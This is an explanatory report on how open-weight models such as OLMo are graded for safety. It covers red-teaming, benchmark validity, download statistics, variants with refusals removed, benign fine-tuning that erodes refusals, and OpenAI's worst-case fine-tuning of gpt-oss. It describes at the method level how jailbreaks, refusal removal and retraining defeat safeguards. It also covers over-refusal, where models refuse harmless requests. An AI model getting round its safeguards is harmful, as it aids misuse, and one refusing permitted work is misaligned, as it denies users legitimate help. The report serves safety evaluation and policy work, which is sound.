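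Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The event's card seemed to allow this, since legal advice is a common use. Another Ai2 document, which the participants had not seen, ruled it out. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. The model stayed the same because the flaw was the mismatch between OLMo's behavior and the card. AILuminate would count the same advice, given without a disclaimer, as a violation under either version of the card.

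The panel also found a problem with its own set-up. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports reflected this design choice, which nobody had explained to the participants. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document safety for the whole system, because a small change in how its parts fit together can change the results.

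They also compare two ways of writing a scope, and expect the best solution to combine them. With a denylist, a developer allows every use until someone shows it is unsafe, as happened with legal advice. With an allowlist, the developer names the supported uses, and users should assume everything else is unsupported. For an open research model, the allowlist could be very short. It would show which claims a tester could fairly check, though it would not stop anyone from misusing the weights.

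The event is good evidence that testers can judge OLMo against a stated purpose. It is weaker evidence about how to judge a research model, because the organizers wrote a much broader purpose than the one in Ai2's usual documentation. They described a general assistant, so the hackers were in effect testing a hypothetical product built from OLMo.

### Reasons to grade it anyway

Ai2 trained OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct to answer requests as a chatbot does, which puts it within the scope of AILuminate, since that includes systems "fine-tuned for chat or following instructions". Someone who asks it about methods of suicide gets the same answer whether or not the documentation describes it as a research artifact. The licence also lets anyone put the model into a product, and the users of that product may never see the model card.

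Leaving the model out is also risky. A buyer who sees "Very Good" beside Gemma 2 9B and nothing beside OLMo might assume that two free models of similar size are about equally safe. It is unclear how often buyers would make this mistake, but a public result would prevent it.

Statements of intended use are also easy to ignore. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from benchmarking. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers mainly for comparison with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Developers including Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety. If AI developers overlook how a benchmark is meant to be used, small companies can easily overlook the same information about a model.

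These are good reasons to test OLMo and publish the result, and to reject the complaint that nobody should test a research model at all. They make the grade valid for people who might offer the bare model to the public, but they don't make "Poor" a valid judgment of Ai2's decision to release it.

### Safety scores and general ability

Even for a company that wants a chatbot, the grade is useful only if it reflects how a model handles harmful requests. Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If AILuminate did too, a small research model would get a bad grade just for being small.

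Ren and colleagues tested how closely a range of safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine them into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture the largest differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They called presenting capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing".

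Their models are now old, but Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The method extends item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its common form, the probability that a model passes a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88% with a = 1 and 99.8% with a = 3. BenchMIRT allows several abilities at once. Ai2 did not tell it which benchmarks were about safety, and it still found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

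| Benchmark | Capability (Ren and colleagues) | General reasoning (Ai2) | Safety, size only (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgment) | 0.82 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | – | – |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.77 on clear questions, −0.37 on ambiguous ones | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | −0.28 to −0.43, with jailbreaks | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge, where lacking it scores higher) | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.89 | 0.21 |

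HarmBench is the most similar to AILuminate, and it mostly measures safety. Size is therefore probably a minor factor in OLMo's grade. Gemma 2 9B is only slightly larger and received a "Very Good", which also suggests this. A few of AILuminate's categories may depend more on ability. For example, a model with poor factual knowledge is more likely to invent a damaging claim about a living person, which would count as defamation.

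ToxiGen, the test on which OLMo did well after instruction tuning, correlated only weakly with both abilities. The models averaged 92% on it, so it could hardly distinguish between them. Ai2 notes that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that a different set of benchmarks might reveal different abilities.

### One grade for several behaviours

Refusing harmful requests may not be a single trait either. Stewart and colleagues examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. On three of the four datasets that test refusal, nearly every model passed nearly every question, so only HarmBench showed clear differences between models. They hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model that assumed one underlying ability had an error of 0.322. Assuming separate abilities for direct requests, requests within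 a longer context and copyright requests reduced the error to 0.258.

Copyright stood out most. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorized them, and memorization has little to do with how often it refuses. AILuminate also has an intellectual property category and adds it to the same total as weapons and self-harm. The analysis requires every model's result on every prompt, so outsiders can't repeat it on the official AILuminate test.

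One of their results counts against the idea that safety tests such as HarmBench are unfair to open models. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open ones 0.507, but when they compared models with the same overall refusal ability, no individual question favoured either group. The questions seem to work the same way for both, although they did not examine research models without safety tuning separately.

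Refusal tests also reward excessive caution in systems that don't refuse everything. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 chat models. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, so scores on one kind of test account for roughly half of the variation in scores on the other. A model could still do well on both, but AILuminate cannot distinguish such a model from one that refuses too much.

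BenchMIRT instead places such harmless requests closer to general reasoning. One likely reason is that Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none. On either analysis, a single average hides the difference between a careful model and one that refuses too readily.

A grade from one benchmark may not carry over to another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. OLMo would probably do badly on any test of refusal, but the order of the models above it could change a lot. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, found that 68% of the benchmarks it covered used isolated, single-turn exchanges, as AILuminate does.

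### Base models

The measurement problem is worst for base models. Stewart and colleagues describe refusal as a disposition that comes from a particular kind of training, which base models haven't had. If a base model responds to a request for bomb instructions by listing similar requests, the evaluator finds no violation, even though the model hasn't refused. The result can also depend on the prompt's format, since the same request is more likely to get an answer when it is laid out as the first half of a question-and-answer page.

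That makes the violation rate of a base model, such as the base version of Olmo 3, hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues found broadly similar links with capability in 27 base models, but several of their tests were multiple-choice, which a base model can take without holding a conversation.

AILuminate covers only systems tuned for chat or instructions, so it rightly excludes base models. The graded OLMo is tuned this way and falls within that scope. It can interpret requests and usually attempts to fulfil them, so its high rate of violations reflects a real property of the model.

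## What do people do with open models after release?

Ai2 can state what a model is for, but it can't control what people do with the weights after downloading them. The best public evidence of what people do comes from Hugging Face, which listed 2,977,069 models in June 2026. Most have a download count, and many uploaders name the model they started from.

This evidence is relevant to two claims about research models. Ai2 presents OLMo as a tool for scientists, which would be misleading if many people used it as an ordinary chatbot. Critics of untuned releases may also worry that such a model is a convenient starting point for anyone who wants an unrestricted AI.

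### How researchers trace families and count downloads

People who build a new model from an existing one can tag it with the parent's name and the type of derivative: a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model), a quantized copy (compressed to run on cheaper hardware) or a merge of several models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these tags for 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model: 13 quantized copies and 5 fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. The deepest trees reached nearly 40 generations.

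These trees are incomplete. Tags are voluntary, so a model seems to have no parent if its uploader leaves the tag out, and derivatives that people keep private do not appear. The trees also split some families. Alibaba released each size of Qwen1.5 as a separate base model, so Laufer and colleagues treat the sizes as unrelated.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied how models are used rather than their ancestry. Several of them work at Hugging Face and had access to its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads. For 2,875 of the most popular models, they paid trained annotators to record the parent model, the training methods and whether the training data was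 public, so their lineage data depends less on uploaders' tags but covers only popular models.

Downloads are very concentrated. About 0.15% of models (2,875) received 49.6% of all downloads, while the million or so models that Longpre and colleagues dropped received 2.4% in total. Concentration fell until 2024, as downloads shifted from Google, Meta and OpenAI to volunteers and small groups. It began rising again in 2025 because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

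Download counts can overstate how many people use a model, because software causes many downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches a small model called OPT-125M during testing, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues partly correct for this by counting only downloads in a model's first year, before automatic requests come to dominate. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy.

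*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) mentions both problems but finds that the available measures of use mostly show the same trends. Its figures are the most useful here because they cover only about 1,500 leading language models. Lambert helped develop Ai2's Olmo 3, though the figures are not very favorable to Ai2.

### Research models beside commercial ones

By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 942.1 million downloads for Qwen and 476.0 million for Llama. They counted 14.8 million for Ai2 between August 2025 and 27 March 2026. Qwen's total rose by about 617 million between September and March, more than 40 times Ai2's figure, over a slightly shorter period.

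Single models show a similar gap. Hugging Face's public counter covers the past 30 days, so these are monthly figures:

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B July 2024 SFT | 3,066 | December 2024 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 56,041 | February 2026 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 48,600 | May 2026 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 54,095 | August 2026 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,030,000 | June 2026 |
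| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8,790,000 | June 2026 |

The first row shows downloads for an earlier training stage of the model that MLCommons graded, counted in the month of the grade. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B July 2024 SFT* also listed four quantized copies, and Hugging Face had added a notice that the model did not have "enough activity" for its shared hosting service. The graded Instruct version probably had more downloads, since people tend to prefer the final stage, but it is unlikely to have had nearly as many as the popular models of the time.

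The version of Pythia with 160 million parameters had 13.4 million downloads by 23 May 2026, almost as many as Lambert and Brand counted for Ai2's models in eight months. They warn that automated tests inflate the figures for small models. Pythia-160M is also far too weak to be a useful chatbot, so its downloads don't suggest much misuse. Lambert and Brand give no figure for Apertus because their European data covers only Mistral and Hugging Face's own models.

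Developers' own totals tend to be larger. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that people had downloaded its models and datasets more than 50 million times since spring 2024. That total includes models for robots and Earth observation, so OLMo accounts for only part of it. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months. That is over three times what Qwen would reach in six months at the highest monthly rate Lambert and Brand reported. The Fortune figure may cover more models or more platforms.

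Alibaba also told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted about half as many on its platform in August 2026, 151,448, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. That is 4.7 times the number for Llama, and people were adding 180 to 210 more every day. Lambert and Brand attribute 69% of new derivatives in February to Qwen and 11% to Llama. Ai2's page for the Olmo 3 7B base model showed 58 adapters that month. Fine-tunes and quantized copies would add to that number, but probably not enough to bring it close to Qwen's total.

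People without the hardware or skill to run a model depend on companies that host it. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many such companies. According to its page for *OLMo 7B Instruct*, the predecessor of the graded model, no provider has served that model since 23 October 2025. Hugging Face listed no hosting company for the Olmo 3 7B base model in February 2026.

Commercial models can also disappear from a hosting service's usage rankings. In January 2025 Llama accounted for 37.4% of the open-model text that OpenRouter's users processed, but by August it had dropped out of the top ten. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in January 2026, with 31.1% and 27.2%. These shares cover only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it favours models that people can't get through other services.

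These figures suggest that OLMo 7B has too few users to trigger the "Common Use" clause that Cattell and colleagues proposed. A company could be running it privately for many customers without anyone outside knowing, but that would be an odd choice when much better models of the same size are also free.

### What derivatives are for

Many derivatives exist to make a model easier to run. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups, which mostly repackage other people's models, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Someone who installs a model on a laptop is therefore quite likely to get it from a volunteer and never visit the developer's page.

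Other derivatives specialize. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents and that the one that remains is usually English. The model with the most direct descendants in their data generates images. Volunteers have made large collections of image-model adapters, each for a particular artistic style. Startups often use open models as standard components of their products, according to Hugging Face (2026).

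Some derivatives of Olmo 3 are clearly for research. One developer published modified versions of the 7B model, titled *Experimental Checkpoints*, for studying fine-tuning methods. Users must request access, and the developer warns that the models have "No Safety Alignment" and prohibits their use in any product. This is the kind of work Ai2 says it wants to support, but there is no good estimate of how many OLMo derivatives are like this.

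Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. Measuring how often that happens takes experiments, since download counts don't record it.

### Licences and warnings

Developers can limit how people use a model by putting conditions in its licence. To see whether these conditions are passed on, Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 derivative models with those of their parents. In 15% of cases the licence was different, and usually looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement. When derivatives of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.

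A new label does not necessarily cancel the original terms, and many of these changes may well be breaches. But a user who reads only the label would not know that the terms exist. The original licence also becomes less common with each generation. If 15% of derivatives changed their licence in each generation, and none changed back, only 61% would still have the original after three (0.85³ ≈ 0.61).

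Developers drop more licence conditions when they build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses and used a permissive licence. Many models also have no documented licence. Longpre and colleagues found that such models received 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025.

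Ai2 releases OLMo under Apache 2.0, so the model has no use restrictions that could be lost after release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 223 used the same licence. In all, 61.4% of the 500 had a permissive open-source licence, and 17.8% had a custom licence with an acceptable-use policy. The paper argues that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that a developer can't effectively add limits on use. On its *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* page, Ai2 names the Apache licence and then states that the model is "intended for research and educational use". If the paper is right, this statement is a request that users are not bound to follow.

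The research label and the warning about harmful output therefore depend almost entirely on the model card. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of all models had a card, with a median length of about 240 words. Derivatives nearly always had one, but on average it was half as long as the parent's, and about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". They did not check how often the cards mention safety. An automatically generated card seems unlikely to repeat Ai2's warning unless the software copied it from the parent's card.

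A model's harm grade does not carry over to its derivatives. Someone who downloads a quantized copy of OLMo from a volunteer's page may see neither Ai2's warning nor MLCommons's "Poor" grade.

### Variants with refusals removed

Some people modify safety-tuned models to stop them from refusing requests, then share the results. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) looked for such variants on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. A keyword search and a check of known producers' pages gave 17,727 candidates. A language model classed 3,471 of these as original variants and 8,164 as repackaged copies. Together, the variants and copies make up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face.

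People published about 89 original variants a month until November 2025, when a new tool made the work much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards.

10a Labs did not have people check the language model's classifications, so the error rate is unknown. Its count also leaves out other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, and anything people share privately.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found more variants, identifying 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new variants rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The study's total is very close to the 11,635 originals and copies combined that 10a Labs found, but this could be a coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and used different methods. Only 16.5% of the variants in the earlier study carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some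 audiences.

The variants in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. That total is more than three times the number of downloads for everything Ai2 has published since spring 2024, including datasets. The ten most popular variants had at least 2.5 million downloads each, which raises the average considerably, so a typical variant probably had far fewer than 15,000.

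10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended these variants. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each. A quarter of the projects were explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing harmful software. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. These figures count projects rather than incidents, and some projects may have no users.

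Removing a variant from Hugging Face has little effect once other people have copied it. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from the platform after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the models remained available elsewhere. A developer who regretted releasing an untuned model would have the same problem.

### Where people who want an unrestricted model start

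A person who wants a model that answers everything could download OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct and use it unmodified. They could also remove the refusals from a stronger model, or download a version with the refusals already removed. Based on the data, most people seem to choose models from stronger commercial families.

Of the repositories that 10a Labs studied, 57% came from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Llama accounted for 52% of the Western group, Gemma for 17% and Mistral for 15%, while Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese group. Together, these four families accounted for nearly four-fifths of all the repositories. 10a Labs does not name OLMo, Pythia or Apertus among the model families.

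One company that sells access to AI models commissioned its own variant of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, though it could presumably have started from almost any open model. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of the variant.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) gives a smaller but more direct comparison. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusals.) The study covered ten parent models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Other people had already published variants of nine of them with refusals removed. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, but the study's author has since released five such variants of it.

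People may just use whatever is popular, so this evidence doesn't prove that they avoid research models because they are research models. 10a Labs attributes the number of Qwen variants mainly to Qwen's wide use. Ai2's models received roughly 1% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked after August 2025. If variants were proportional to downloads, only a few dozen of the 3,471 would come from OLMo. Convenience also matters. A single family of variants is used in 30% of the GitHub projects, mostly because a popular program for running models at home offers it by default.

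A more serious gap is that these studies count only models that someone has deliberately altered. The graded OLMo has hardly any refusals to remove, so someone could use it for harm without altering it, and the counts would miss them. Downloads give a rough upper limit on how common this could be. In August 2026 a Hugging Face listing showed 2.39 million downloads for one Qwen variant with its refusals removed. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct had 54,095 that month, and the older, weaker 7B model is unlikely to have had more. Most of OLMo's downloads would come from researchers and automated software, though this does not rule out a few dangerous users.

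Meta and Alibaba publish both base and tuned models in these families, and 10a Labs does not report which kind each variant came from. Some people who want an unrestricted model may therefore start from an untuned commercial model rather than a research model. Commercial base models are very popular. By May 2026, the base version of Llama 3 8B had 42.3 million downloads, slightly more than the 42.0 million for the Instruct version. That is nearly three times what Lambert and Brand counted for all of Ai2's language models since August 2025. Like any base model, the base version of Llama 3 8B has no AILuminate grade.

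The low demand for OLMo as a starting point may partly reflect how weak the older versions were. In Ai2's own tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, OLMo 2 32B scored 10.6, Qwen 3 32B scored 57.5, and the newer Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 54.7. Someone choosing a model for its abilities had an obvious reason to prefer Qwen to OLMo 2, but has much less reason to prefer Qwen 3 to Olmo 3.1.

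## How much protection does safety tuning give once weights are public?

Gemma 2 9B earned "Very Good" on AILuminate and OLMo earned "Poor", mostly because Google had trained its model to refuse harmful requests and Ai2 had not. But both models' weights are public, so anyone can retrain Gemma until it stops refusing. One objection to grading open models is therefore that users can remove the property that earned a good grade.

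How much protection safety tuning gives depends on who is using the model. A student who downloads Gemma and chats with it gets all the refusals that Google built in. A company that fine-tunes it to answer customers' emails may weaken those refusals without noticing. A fraudster who wants help with a scam can remove them on purpose.

### Running the model unchanged

For people who use an open model as released, safety tuning works much as it does in a closed chatbot. Latif and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the final Think model to 7.6% and the final Instruct model to 3.9%. Anyone could undo this training, but most people have no reason to. Many of the people a refusal is meant to protect, such as a teenager asking about self-harm, will never alter a model's weights.

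A grade therefore predicts fairly well what the student will see, as long as the student's set-up resembles the one that was graded, but small differences can matter. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that makes them reason before answering, and Latif and colleagues tested the same weights with the switch off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

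Compressing a model may also weaken its protection. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, cite experiments suggesting that compressing a model to 2 bits per weight leaves it more vulnerable than compressing it to 4 or 8 bits. A student with an old laptop is likely to pick a heavily compressed copy, and the original model's grade may overstate the safety of that copy.

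### Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose

The company's case is more surprising, because its training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first drew wide attention to the problem. They trained two safety-tuned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, for one pass on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

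| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models became more willing to help with malware, fraud and political campaigning than with most other things. Careless training settings made the damage worse. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, and no mixture came close to the original 5.5%.

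Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, repeated the experiment with newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any questions about safety, and saved 150 checkpoints. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench increased substantially in every case. The increase was much smaller when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so most of it seems to come from the new content rather than from retraining itself.

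The paper describes both models in this replication as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions, including harmful ones.

Their other main finding doesn't depend on this. They ran each training job five times, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful answers from otherwise identical Llama models ranged from 73% to 82%. Two companies could therefore use the same training method and data and get models that differ noticeably in safety.

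Two papers from 2026 support this. *RefusalGuard* reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. The largest effect was in models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports that training on harmless recordings raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers chose the harmless recordings most likely to weaken safety, so this is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary company should expect.

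After the training, the audio models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for text models, in which harmless training disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal. If this is right, refusals should be easy to lose but also fairly easy to restore. Latif and colleagues made a reasoning model noticeably safer with only 30 different training prompts, and it kept most of its ability in mathematics, but they tried this on only one model.

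It is unclear how often fine-tuning weakens refusals outside the laboratory. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested 14 small Llama and Qwen models from Hugging Face, but the sample was hand-picked and included some models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. A developer who discovers the problem also can't repair other people's copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting its own model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas an open-weight update helps only those who install it.

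The original model's grade is therefore weak evidence about the company's email assistant. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody has to evaluate a derivative before people use it. The company is in the best position to do that evaluation, and *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a tool for this kind of check, argues the same.

The grade may still indicate the company's starting point. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo before training and remained safer afterwards on both datasets they shared. With only two models, this could easily be chance. A "Poor" grade probably carries over to derivatives more reliably than a "Very Good" one, because harmless training can erode refusals but is unlikely to create them.

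### Removing refusals on purpose

The objection is strongest in the fraudster's case. People can remove a model's refusals cheaply, and those without the skill can download a variant with the refusals already removed. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power to run and retrain that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them this way. This gives some protection, but it comes from the model's size rather than its safety tuning, so a model of 7 or 9 billion parameters doesn't have it.

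Suppose that one open model gives hazardous responses to 1% of harmful requests and another to 40%. Once someone removes the refusals from both, each rate is close to 100%, and the 40-fold difference behind their grades disappears. The remaining difference is how useful their answers are to a criminal, which a harm grade doesn't measure. So the grade predicts almost nothing about what a determined person can get from the weights, and at most shows whether that person has to remove refusals first.

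### What OpenAI found in gpt-oss

A developer has to remove a model's refusals and then test what it can do to find out how useful its answers could be. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and over a million dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

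OpenAI gave the larger version of gpt-oss two kinds of extra training. One brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. The other was meant to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two areas where misuse could do severe damage. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

One of the biology tests, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows how a model's willingness to answer differs from its capability. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A test of the released model's responses to these questions would have made it look safe, even though it could be trained to outperform the experts.

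A high score on such a test doesn't show that a release would be dangerous, so Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with others. The most important comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, the two performed about equally.

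They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but usually by a small margin. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version without web access. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology but would not substantially advance it.

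In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. The model's small gain on professional hacking competitions was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Every model failed completely in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. The released gpt-oss had refused none of the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the only protection was a weak one, the model's lack of skill.

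According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area.

The study has some weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues admit. They did not retrain the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to them than it is, an error on the side of caution. But they mainly used one style of training and did not try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had left out of its original data, so a real attacker might get further than they did. OpenAI also judged its own product against its own threshold.

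Comparing new models only with existing ones can also be misleading, because a series of harmless-looking releases, each only slightly better than the last, can add up to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues therefore said that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. The results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

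Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on Inkling, an open-weight model, and four outside organizations ran tests. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" because a model could also make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

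This kind of test is simpler for the graded OLMo because it has hardly any refusals to remove. An ordinary test of its knowledge comes close to measuring what a fraudster could get from it, though further training could increase that amount.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer could also prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction, so halving the data had little visible effect.

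*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) went much further. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design as Pythia. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, including a lot of harmless biology. A gentler version used a second AI model to identify and keep some of the harmless documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

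The filtered models were tested on WMDP's biology questions, which avoid truly dangerous details. On the harder format, in which a model does not see the possible answers side by side, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly broke the best of the other defences. Protection from filtering would therefore survive the company's email project, but refusals might not.

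O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about their results. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run it could run it for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as any other model, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Another defence, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

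Filtering also seems to fail for toxicity and for a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost anything. If so, filtering cannot replace safety tuning for the student, who mostly needs a model that responds sensibly to requests about self-harm, hatred or crime.

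### Later work on filtering

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Filtering worked better as the models grew, but larger models also needed proportionally less retraining to recover the knowledge.

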